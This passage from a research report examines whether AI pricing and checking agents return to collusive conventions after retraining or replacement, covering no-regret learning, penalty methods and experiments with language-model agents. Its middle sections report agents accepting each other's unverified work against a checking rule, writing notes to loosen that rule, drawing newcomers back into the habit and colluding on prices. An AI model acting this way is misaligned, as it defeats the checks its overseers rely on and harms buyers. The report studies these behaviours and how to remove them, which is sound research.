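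## Can one agent be given a goal or a rule that stops it from returning?

The retrained agents described so far all tried to maximise their own long-run profit, so they had a reason to return to high prices whenever those were most profitable. An operator could change the agent's goal or how it learns, so that the old behaviour is no longer its best choice even if its partners never change. For example, the operator could make the agent ignore the threat of retaliation, reduce its reward when it retaliates, or have it count other agents' rewards as partly its own.

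### Minimising regret

An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always choosing the single best action, given what the other agents actually did. If a seller charges $p_t$ in period $t$ and its rival charges $r_t$, the seller's average regret over $n$ periods is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\pi(p, r_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\pi(p_t, r_t)\right].$$

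A no-regret algorithm guarantees that this average shrinks to zero or below over time, whatever the rival does.

The calculation takes the rival's past prices as given, so it leaves out retaliation. Suppose a petrol station faces a rival that plays tit-for-tat, and both post the high price for 100 days. The station earns 1,000. By the formula, always posting low against the rival's 100 high prices would have earned 1,500, so the station's regret is 5 a day. But a station that posted low every day would actually earn only 510, because the rival would copy it from the second day. Its regret would still be zero, because low was the best reply to the prices the rival actually posted. A no-regret station therefore ends up posting low, although high is the best response in the repeated game.

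*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a standard method called exponential weights. After each period, the algorithm calculates what every available price would have earned and adds it to that price's running total. It then picks the next price at random, with exponentially higher probability for prices with larger totals. With $k$ prices and a maximum profit of $h$ per period, its expected regret after $n$ periods is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ per period. For 15 prices, this bound is about 3 per cent of the maximum profit after 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Q-learners need 1.5 million periods to settle, but exponential weights requires the profit that every other price would have earned, which a real shop can only estimate.

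### One no-regret seller among many

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proves that one no-regret seller can be enough to bring down prices in a large market. The paper is about a person who sets prices by hand among sellers that use AI agents, but the mathematics applies equally to a retrained program. In the model, $N$ sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and the cheapest seller takes the whole market. The monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. The sellers start in an equilibrium of the repeated game, and then one switches to a no-regret algorithm while the others keep their original strategies.

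If the other sellers respond to any undercut by charging 0 forever, the no-regret seller soon undercuts and the price collapses. But the others could use a milder threat, such as charging $1/N$ after an undercut. Each seller earns $1/N$ at the monopoly price, so this threat still deters a seller that cares about long-run profit. The no-regret seller undercuts anyway, learns to charge just below $1/N$, and makes every sale. It earns about as much as before, while buyers pay roughly $1/N$ instead of 1.

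The price can't stay much higher than this if the seller that switches was the lowest earner. In the original equilibrium, the sellers share a total profit of at most 1, so the lowest earner gets at most $c = 1/N$. It can't earn more than that by switching, since its old strategy was a best response. The no-regret guarantee then implies that no fixed price would have earned it noticeably more than $c$ either. A fixed price $p$ earns $p$ whenever every rival charges more, so the rivals' lowest price can exceed $p$ in at most a share $c/p$ of periods. Adding this up over all prices limits the average price that buyers pay:

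$$c + \int_c^1 \frac{c}{p}\,dp = c\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{c}\right) = \frac{1 + \ln N}{N}.$$

| Number of sellers | Highest average price that can survive (monopoly = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

Collina and colleagues also construct an equilibrium in which the price stays at this limit, so no stronger guarantee is possible. With two sellers, the guarantee protects buyers very little. It becomes much stronger as more sellers switch to no-regret algorithms. If $M$ sellers use them, the average price is at most $M/e^{M-1}$, whatever the remaining sellers do. This bound is 0.74 for two such sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

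When only one seller switches to no-regret learning, a similar limit holds if that seller is in the lower half of earners, but not if it is the highest earner. Suppose one seller always charges just under 1 and makes every sale, while the others charge 1 and threaten only each other. If the favoured seller becomes a no-regret learner, it will keep charging just under 1, because that is also its best fixed price. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might do better to check the less profitable sellers than the most profitable ones.

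The guarantee also fails if the partners can form a new equilibrium once they know who has switched. The average price can then stay close to 1, however many sellers there are. With three or more sellers, the others could keep charging 1, threaten only each other, and leave the whole market to the no-regret seller. They would earn nothing, so this outcome is unlikely, but it shows that the limit depends on the partners' strategies staying fixed.

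Real pricing agents may not meet the proof's starting assumption either, which is that the old strategy earned at least as much as a no-regret algorithm would. If the partners are as exploitable as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, a no-regret seller might earn more than its predecessor, and the price could then stay above the limits in the table.

### How a rival can keep prices high

A rival that faces a no-regret seller can keep prices high without threatening it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market with two sellers, one of which uses a no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price at random from the same distribution in every period, regardless of what happened before.

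Suppose the rival picks prices uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A seller that charges $p$ then sells in a fraction $1-p$ of periods and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so the no-regret seller learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25. The rival earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to 0.

The rival can do much better by drawing its prices from a particular distribution. Suppose it never charges less than 0.37, and charges more than $p$ with probability $0.37/p$ for any $p$ from 0.37 up to the top price of 1. The no-regret seller then earns about 0.37 at any price in that range. If the rival charges the top price slightly more often, the no-regret seller settles just below 1. The rival undercuts it 63 per cent of the time and also earns about 0.37 on average, so buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reached this figure numerically for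 grids of up to 200 prices. They also prove that prices stay at some constant share of the monopoly level against any no-regret algorithm, including in a market with more gradual demand, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price.

The rival gives up some sales by pricing at random, but this keeps the no-regret seller's price high. The rival could make every sale by always charging slightly less than the no-regret seller, but the no-regret seller would then lower its own price.

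A stricter learning rule does not solve this. An algorithm has no swap regret if, for each price it charged, no other price would have earned more in the periods when it charged that one. Such an algorithm adapts faster than an ordinary no-regret learner when its rival's behaviour changes. In an example from Hartline's review, a rival plays one way for half the game and then switches. The ordinary learner keeps responding to the old average and misses the action that now earns the most, which lets the rival earn far more than it could with any fixed strategy. A learner with no swap regret avoids this, but it still settles on a high price against a rival that prices at random. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that these two strategies can form an approximate Nash equilibrium, so neither seller can gain much by changing.

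If both sellers use algorithms with no swap regret, prices fall to the competitive level. The same is true in the basic market if both use common no-regret methods such as exponential weights. This result isn't guaranteed if only one seller uses such an algorithm. In a two-seller market, that seller's profit might fall from half the monopoly profit to 0.37 of it, while buyers save about a quarter.

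Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to calling this pattern collusion, arguing that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and that here only the seller that prices at random is behaving uncompetitively. The pattern still counts as collusion in the broad sense used here, since both sellers gain at buyers' expense, but not in economists' narrower sense. The dispute affects whom a regulator should hold responsible. Hartline accepts that it may be hard to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that simply prices badly, and concludes that regulation would have to cover both.

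### A penalty for retaliating

Sivachandran and Paleja try to remove retaliation from the agent itself. Their method, called CURB, compares the prices that an agent charges after its rival has cut its price with those it charges after its rival has not. It then subtracts a penalty from the agent's profit:

$$\pi_j - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{p}\left|P_j(p \mid \text{cut}) - P_j(p \mid \text{no cut})\right|.$$

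$P_j$ is the probability that agent $j$ charges the price $p$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Half the sum is 0 if the agent behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. In the experiments, a rival's price counts as a cut if it is below the median of that rival's recent prices, and the program estimates the probabilities from the last 500 periods.

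For two agents, Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough penalty removes punishment from any simple penal code that the agents settle on. This does not guarantee competitive prices, because two agents that always charge the monopoly price would incur no penalty. The method therefore also gives each agent five invented updates every 100 periods. In these updates, the agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not react, which raises the estimated value of undercutting.

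They tested the method in the market of Calvano and colleagues, running each setting 20 times. Without the method, the average profit gain was 0.88. With both parts of the method and $\lambda = 0.2$, it fell to 0.003, and both agents charged about 1.47, the competitive price. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the false experiences alone had almost no effect. With three firms, $\lambda = 0.2$ was only partly effective, but $\lambda = 0.5$ brought the profit gain close to zero. The method also worked for agents that use neural networks, and in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices.

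The penalty worked in these experiments at values too small for the theorem to cover. The proof requires the penalty, $\lambda$, to be at least as large as the gap between the highest and lowest profits possible in one period. That gap is about 1 in the 15-price market, on the scale where the monopoly profit is 1, but the largest penalty tested was 0.5.

The penalty applies to any reaction to a price cut, whether or not the agent learned it as a punishment. When Sivachandran and Paleja forced one agent to cut its price, an ordinary rival cut its price too, but a rival trained with the penalty alone did not react. The method might therefore also remove the accidental low prices that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe. Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether it works when something other than punishment keeps prices high.

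These experiments don't show what a single adopter would achieve, because every agent in them used the method. The formula suggests that the penalty alone would do little against a frozen partner that retaliates. The adopter could charge the high price in every period, which would never provoke its partner and would incur no penalty, because the adopter would not be reacting to anything. The false experiences might lead it to undercut its partner, but its real experience of retaliation would discourage that.

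A learning partner has more effect, because it can learn that the adopter no longer retaliates. If the adopter stays at the monopoly price, the partner can undercut it in every period. The adopter then earns less than it would under competition, so it has a reason to lower its price too. Buyers would then benefit, but this change depends on the partner undercutting to increase its own profit, and the adopter loses profit before it lowers its price.

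### Caring about others' rewards

An older proposal changes whose reward the agent tries to increase. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give one agent the reward

$$(1-\alpha)R_{\text{own}} + \alpha R_{\text{partner}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it values its partner's reward as much as its own.

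In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging alone. Suppose a joint hunt earns each player 2, foraging always earns 1, and hunting alone earns −2. Both "everyone hunts" and "everyone forages" are equilibria, and the first is better for both players. But a selfish player will hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. Learning agents that start with some doubt about their partners therefore tend to settle on foraging.

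With $\alpha = 0.5$, the required probability falls to 37.5 per cent, because the agent also counts the loss its partner would suffer by hunting alone. This makes the agent more likely to hunt, which gives its partner a reason to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's $\alpha$ enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their experiments with pairs, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, but did not guarantee success.

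Larger groups were harder to change. In a five-agent star network, where the other agents deal only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial could have a large effect. But even several prosocial agents sometimes failed to help when every agent dealt with every other, or in a game where the group's result depended on whoever put in the least effort. This resembles the earlier example of agents that exchange messages in different formats, where one agent switching was not enough to make the others follow.

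In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosocial agent can keep to its new behaviour and still fail to change its partner's. In the fishing example, an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ values restraint at 3 if the other company also shows restraint and at 2.5 if it overfishes. It values overfishing at 2.5 and 1 in the same two cases, so it always shows restraint. But a selfish partner facing constant restraint still earns more by overfishing, whereas in a stag hunt it would do best to follow the changed agent. One company now overfishes the lake instead of two, which may help the village, but the changed agent's profit falls from 1 to 0 a season.

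In a pricing market, making an agent care about its rival would make things worse for buyers. An agent that values its rival's profit as much as its own tries to maximise their joint profit, which is highest at the monopoly price. To help buyers, the operator would have to make the agent value their gains. If it values those gains as much as its own profit, the demand formula implies that its best price in any single period is the unit cost of 1, whatever its rival charges. The agent then has no reason to return to the high price, but it earns no profit.

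The agent loses less profit if it gives buyers' gains a smaller weight. If that weight is half the weight on its own profit, and its rival maximises its own profit in each period, the agent charges about 1.30 and the rival about 1.41, both below the usual competitive price of 1.473. The agent earns 0.17 per period, compared with 0.22 under ordinary competition and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

### Would the owner keep the change?

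An agent may indefinitely keep a goal that lowers its own payoff, but its owner can change the goal back. In a stag hunt the owner has little reason to, because once both agents hunt, the prosocial agent's own payoff is 2 instead of 1. The owner could then remove the prosocial goal, since hunting is now also the best selfish response. A seller that gives up high prices gets no such gain later.

Collina and colleagues prove their limit on prices only for cases where the old strategy earned the owner at least as much as the no-regret algorithm does. In those cases, the owner gains nothing by switching and may lose a great deal. With the mild threat of $1/N$, the loss is close to zero. If the others respond by charging 0 forever, the owner loses everything, and going back to the old strategy wouldn't help because the others would still charge 0.

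The temptation to return is greatest when the partners go back to high prices after a disturbance, as most of Calvano and colleagues' pairs did within a few periods. An owner who had saved the old table could restore it and, if the partner was still frozen, return to high profits almost at once.

If every firm has adopted a method such as CURB and prices are competitive, one owner gains little by removing it alone, because the best reply to competitive prices is to charge the competitive price too. But if several owners remove it, their agents may learn to collude again. Collusion would benefit all of these owners, since at the level seen without CURB it earned each agent about 0.32 per period instead of 0.22.

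An outside check could deter an owner from going back to collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes testing whether each seller's prices are close to a best response, given some plausible costs and information. A seller can pass regardless of what its rivals do, and, as Hartline's review explains, a regulator can run a test based on swap regret without seeing the program's code. However, the test needs a lot of data. In the version the review describes, halving the allowed regret quadruples the number of periods required. The test can also miss collusion if the regulator doesn't know a seller's costs, because a high price may look like a competitive price for a seller with higher costs.

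Forbidding programs to use information about each other is not a safe substitute. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that in some games, learning without swap regret inevitably creates information that the players can profit from. A ban on all such information could therefore rule out the algorithms that lead to competitive prices when every seller uses them.

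## Do language-model agents return to a convention in the same way?

A language-model agent can pick up a convention by rereading its record of earlier rounds, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing such an agent usually means wiping the record and keeping the weights, whereas retraining changes the weights. Most experiments on established conventions have tested replacement, so their results may not apply to retraining.

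### A checking rule that the agents cannot satisfy

Much of the evidence comes from Cahyono's experiment, which uses a checking task introduced in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). An agent may accept its partner's work only if it has the complete log, a record of every step the partner took. Logs are thousands of characters long, but in the original version of the task each agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, so the rule requires both agents to reject each other's work.

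The reward favours accepting the partner's work. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same task in *PROVE* and found that the partner's work was correct in 87 per cent of episodes. An agent therefore receives an average of 8.7 points for its own verdict if it accepts blindly, and 1.3 if it follows the rule. Across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested, pairs started accepting each other's unverified work in 93.6 per cent of runs.

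These points don't depend on whether the partner also accepts, so an agent has the same reason to accept beside a strict partner as beside a lenient one. A seller's best price, by contrast, depends on how its rival will react. The task is therefore a good test of whether a habit outlasts its cause, but a weaker test of whether partners pull a changed agent back to the convention.

### Stopping the reward

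Cahyono used a shorter version of the task to study what happens after the convention has formed. Each pair played with the reward until there had been two episodes in which both agents accepted. Cahyono saved the transcript at that point and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. Every intervention started from the same 15 histories per model, so differences between interventions can't come from some pairs having been more collusive at the start.

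The table gives the share of the next four or five episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Change to the saved pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
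| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The convention needed the reward to start. Another 45 pairs played ten episodes without a reward, and the two agents in a pair never both accepted in the same episode. Once the convention had formed, it mostly continued without the reward. One Gemini agent recalled that strictness had failed before, wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted.

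Accepting didn't lower these agents' scores, however, because no verdict earned points any more. When every action earns the same reward, game theory doesn't predict a return to the rule. The result shows that the agents didn't go back to the rule by themselves, but not that they would keep the convention if it lowered their scores.

The penalty tests this more directly, though the loss was probably small. If partners were right 87 per cent of the time here too, an accepting agent would lose 1.3 points per verdict on average and a rejecting one would gain 1.3. When the penalty was unexplained, the agents saw only a lower total for four episodes, so they had little chance to work out why. An audit message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other two models.

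Even the effect of a plain notice may depend on the task. In a pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents searched a database instead of checking code, the convention persisted in just 1 of 25 episodes after a notice that rewards had stopped. The pilot used only five histories.

### Replacing one agent

Without the reward, newcomers always rejected, but the agents that stayed still accepted in 73 per cent of their verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. The new partners had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted 88 per cent of the time with their old partners and Gemini agents 100 per cent. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference.

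While the reward was still in place, the newcomer rejected at first, but the convention often returned. Cahyono compared pairs that included an experienced agent with pairs of two fresh agents, and counted the convention as formed once both agents had accepted in two episodes. With GPT-6-Luna, it formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with an experienced agent and in 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. With Gemini, it formed in 13 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. DeepSeek pairs always formed it, with or without an experienced agent.

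A pair with one experienced agent may have returned to the convention faster because that agent persuaded the newcomer, or because only one agent still had to learn. The newcomers' verdicts help to separate these explanations. Gemini newcomers accepted 49 per cent of the time when paired with an experienced agent and 22 per cent in fresh pairs, so the experienced partner seems to have persuaded them. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted 40 per cent of the time compared with 31 per cent, but this difference was not consistent across histories. DeepSeek newcomers accepted equally often in both cases. The GPT-6-Luna pairs probably returned faster mostly because only one agent still had to learn.

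With the reward on, the convention also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was based on a different model. It was slowest to return when GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were paired, re-forming in 13 of 30 runs. If an operator replaces one agent while the old reward continues, the newcomer will therefore probably learn the same behaviour, at a speed that depends on the model.

### What the agents remember

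Wiping both memories ended the convention in all three models, so the convention must depend on the record. Cahyono stopped the reward without notice, then deleted one part of the record at a time. GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding when they lost their past messages, and colluded in 26 per cent of episodes when they lost the reasons they had given for earlier verdicts. Gemini pairs' collusion rate fell to 45 per cent without the messages but stayed at 100 per cent without the reasons. DeepSeek pairs' rate stayed at 99 or 100 per cent whichever part was missing.

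Private notes mattered less for sustaining the convention than for starting it. In transcripts from the original study, Luo, Fu and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents based on the model Qwen3.6 had written a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without a log. But when Cahyono deleted such notes later, collusion continued in 66 to 100 per cent of episodes. By then the same reasoning may also have been in the agents' messages and stated reasons.

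In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, the agents remembered only their most recent episodes after the reward stopped. When they remembered two episodes, the convention ended at once. When they remembered five, it continued in 6 of the first 25 episodes and in none of the next 25, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Pairs that kept their full history still colluded 72 per cent of the time. So the unrewarded episodes in which both agents accepted were not enough to sustain the convention.

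Cahyono also took histories from before the first mutual acceptance, which were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier verdicts.

The agents also adapted when the original obstacle disappeared. After a notice that complete logs could now be sent, one agent in each pair received faulty work to judge. Agents with a collusive history accepted it in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Repairing the channel restored real checking without any agent being replaced or penalized.

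Q-learners respond quite differently to a new partner, because their high prices depend on how two particular Q-tables fit together. The language models seem to have learned a more general rule, that a summary is good enough evidence, and they can apply it to any partner's work. Learning this rule didn't make them loyal to their partners. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, none of the 60 answers falsely said yes, even though the partner lost 10 points when the agent told the truth.

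These results may overstate how persistent such conventions are, since Cahyono used only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. The agents also reread their entire transcript each time. An agent that stores a short summary or looks up only parts of its history might lose the convention sooner.

### Retraining the weights

Luo, Fu and colleagues did retrain the weights, using the model Qwen3.6-27B. During training the agents saw the same misleading feedback as before, but the training method scored their verdicts differently:

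| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, partner's work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, partner's work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

A log gives the agent a reason to judge its partner's work properly instead of rejecting everything. Without one, rejecting the work now scores better, however often the partner is right. The method also rewarded agents for doing their own jobs correctly, because an earlier version without this reward had made them worse at those jobs.

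After training on 192 interactions of six episodes each, the model accepted unverified work in 5.5 per cent of its verdicts, down from 72.5 per cent. Two retrained agents both accepted unverified work in 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 65 per cent for two untrained ones. The effect lasted through ten-episode interactions, longer than any in training.

When Luo, Fu and colleagues paired a retrained agent with an untrained one, the retrained agent accepted unverified work in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69 per cent. The retrained agent kept its new behaviour, and mutual acceptance became rare. But the partner hardly changed, so anyone relying on its checks was little better off. Cahyono's replacement runs without the reward had the same uneven result.

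The retrained agent resisted considerable pressure. It received feedback that it was wrong after 86 per cent of its rejections without a log. In response, it wrote a note loosening the rule in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for the untrained model. Even after writing such a note, it accepted in the next episode only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the untrained model.

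This is good evidence that retraining one agent can work when the operator changes the reward. It is weaker evidence about retraining on the old reward, which would still give 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting. The mixed pairs also started without any history, so although the untrained partner became lenient during the interaction, the retrained agent never had to join a partner that was already colluding.

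Simply penalising harmful approvals might not be enough. Suppose that a correct verdict scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra $\lambda$. If the partner is right with probability $p$, Luo, Fu and colleagues show that blind acceptance still pays whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The extra penalty must exceed about 11 at 87 per cent accuracy and must exceed 96 at 98 per cent. Blind acceptance is harder to discourage this way when the partner's work is better, because the agent is less often caught accepting a mistake.

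### Prices in mixed markets

Pricing is closer to the original problem because a seller's profit depends on how its rivals respond. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) put language-model sellers into the market of Calvano and colleagues. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. Two agents told to value future profit settled at a price of about 1.80, a price index of 0.73, while two told to maximise only immediate profit settled at the competitive price of 1.47.

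A patient agent and an impatient one settled at an average price of 1.62, a price index of 0.32, so changing one agent's instructions removed more than half of the price rise. In a run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. By the demand formula, the impatient agent earned about 0.30 per period and the patient one 0.26. Two patient agents would earn about 0.33 each, so the changed agent's owner lost some profit and the rival lost more.

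Hiding the rival's past prices from one agent had a similar effect, lowering the average price to 1.58. In both experiments, though, the difference existed from the first period. Keppo and colleagues didn't change an agent after high prices were established, so the results show that one different agent can hinder a convention but don't show whether it can end one.

Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learner that had trained with another Q-learner. The pair never settled within 1,000 periods. The lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 at the end when the Q-learner was frozen and 1.58 when it kept learning. They suggest that the Q-learner couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. But Q-learners also charge low prices when they meet unfamiliar Q-learners, so the change of partner alone may explain the result. A Q-learner also has very little time to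 adapt in 1,000 periods.

The number of sellers matters too, although less simply than the reported percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the two-seller competitive price, which puts three, four and five sellers at 36, 11 and 3 per cent above it. The competitive price falls as sellers join, however. Recalculating the benchmarks with the demand formula gives a different picture:

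| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even the cheapest of them charged about 15 per cent more than the competitive price on average.

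Instructions can also change every seller at once. With another model, GPT-5-mini, telling both agents to avoid collusion lowered prices from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the unit cost. Keppo and colleagues didn't test giving this instruction to only one agent.

### Who gains when one seller leads

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets with four sellers based on small, cheap models from four companies. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

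| Models used by the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers' profit gain was negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market, not because the sellers competed. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini sellers tended to settle high, but outcomes varied so much from run to run that the differences between individual mixed markets and single-model markets are uncertain.

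Some of the high prices came from tendencies the models already had. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models rarely changed them. The price a market settled at therefore depended partly on its sellers' opening prices.

Sellers that kept prices high often earned less than those that followed. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. An operator who retrains an agent for profit might therefore get a seller that stays just below its rivals' high price, which benefits the operator much more than buyers.

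In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the leader earned more. A larger model held its price steady early on, and a smaller one gradually followed. In the run they describe, the larger model later moved its price to about 1.75 while the smaller model stayed near 1.80, so by the demand formula the larger model earned more. In both studies, the seller with the slightly lower final price earned more, whether or not it had led.

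The followers in Lee's markets kept their advantage because retaliation was rare. After period 30, a seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on its model. If one seller cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 and the other three didn't react, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. A retrained agent might therefore profit by leaving such a convention. But Lee counted every undercut of a cent or more, so these rates don't show how rivals would respond to a cut as large as the one to 1.50.

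### Replacing a seller with a fresh copy

A fresh copy of a language model has no memory of the old convention, but it has the model's habits. Cahyono ran into this problem in a pilot with two GPT-6-Luna sellers. In the three markets that settled on collusive prices, the sellers kept prices collusive in all 30 periods that followed. After Cahyono replaced one seller, both prices were in the collusive range in only 9 of 30 periods. Buyers didn't benefit, because the newcomers opened above the monopoly price.

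Luo, Schoepflin and Wang found that language-model agents with a more collusive record before a pricing game tended to keep or restore high prices, even after a rival had exploited them.

The right remedy depends on what sustains the convention. If high prices depend on the fit between two Q-tables, a new partner usually disrupts them until the agents relearn. If they depend on a remembered history, they can survive a new partner but not erasing all of that history. A tendency in the weights survives both changes and is present in every new copy of the model, so the operator has to retrain the weights, change the instructions or switch to another model. Lee's markets suggest that switching can make things worse. The profit gain was 0.79 with four Claude sellers and 0.92 with two Claude and two Gemini sellers.

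### Conventions without punishment

Some conventions hold without retaliation because an agent that leaves them fails to match the others. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this kind of convention in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using groups of 24 or more language-model agents. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds and had no information about the wider group, yet the groups settled on a single letter.

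An ordinary newcomer would probably adopt the group's letter quickly. In tests of one model with two available letters, agents that remembered only one round switched to their partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time if that round had failed, and kept their own 99.4 per cent of the time if it had succeeded. An agent that had learned a different letter but could still learn from experience would therefore be unlikely to keep it in a settled group.

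Flint Ashery and colleagues tried to overturn the letter a group had settled on by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The calculation that gave a threshold of one third for the message formats would give one half here, because both letters earn the same reward. The measured thresholds ranged from 2 per cent (one committed agent in a group of 48, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct) to 67 per cent (16 in a group of 24, with Llama-2-70b-Chat).

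The thresholds varied so much because the models leaned towards certain letters. These leanings could appear after a few rounds even when individual agents had no initial preference. A small committed minority could overturn a convention if the model tended to abandon that letter, but even a large minority could fail to overturn a favoured one. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents abandoned the weaker letter even when there were no committed agents.

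Critics argued that such behaviour can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces patterns from its training texts. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds by citing the tipping points and the group preferences that arose among initially unbiased agents. The tipping points matter to an operator whatever causes the behaviour, but they may not apply to conventions with higher stakes than the choice of a letter.

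The committed share needed to switch a group also depends on how a study defines success. For most models, Flint Ashery and colleagues required the group to switch within 30 rounds. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead reports the smallest committed share that switches the group in at least half of 200 runs.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, extended the work to sets of eight conventions, using simulations and a mathematical model of large groups. The size of the committed minority needed to change a convention depended strongly on the direction of change. In groups of DeepSeek agents, a minority of 3 per cent could replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63 per cent. For another pair of words, the group switched one way by itself, and no committed group of any size could switch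 it back.

A group that resists a direct change can sometimes be moved in stages. The committed agents first promote an intermediate convention, and once the group has adopted it, they promote the one they want. This can reduce the number of committed agents needed at any one time, and can make an otherwise impossible change feasible. However, in fewer than 10 per cent of the two-stage routes that Flint and colleagues examined, the shares of committed agents needed at the two stages added up to less than the share needed for the direct change.

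## What do real markets show when one firm changes its pricing?

Experiments with simulated sellers leave out much that could determine whether a firm that changes its pricing returns to a convention. In a real market, managers can override a pricing program, other companies can enter, and rivals may take years to respond. But an observer sees only the prices firms charge, not how they would react to prices nobody has tried. Firms also choose when to change their pricing, often because something else in the market is changing.

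The most useful evidence would come from a firm that retrained its pricing program for reasons unrelated to the market while its rivals kept theirs, but there is little direct evidence of this kind. German petrol stations show what happened when firms started using pricing software, and Australian ones show what happened when one retailer could no longer see its rivals' prices. The case against Amazon may be closer to the question, but so far it rests mostly on disputed allegations.

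### German petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the records for every station from 2016 to 2018 to study the spread of pricing software that learns from data. This software became widely available in 2017, but the records don't show which stations used it.

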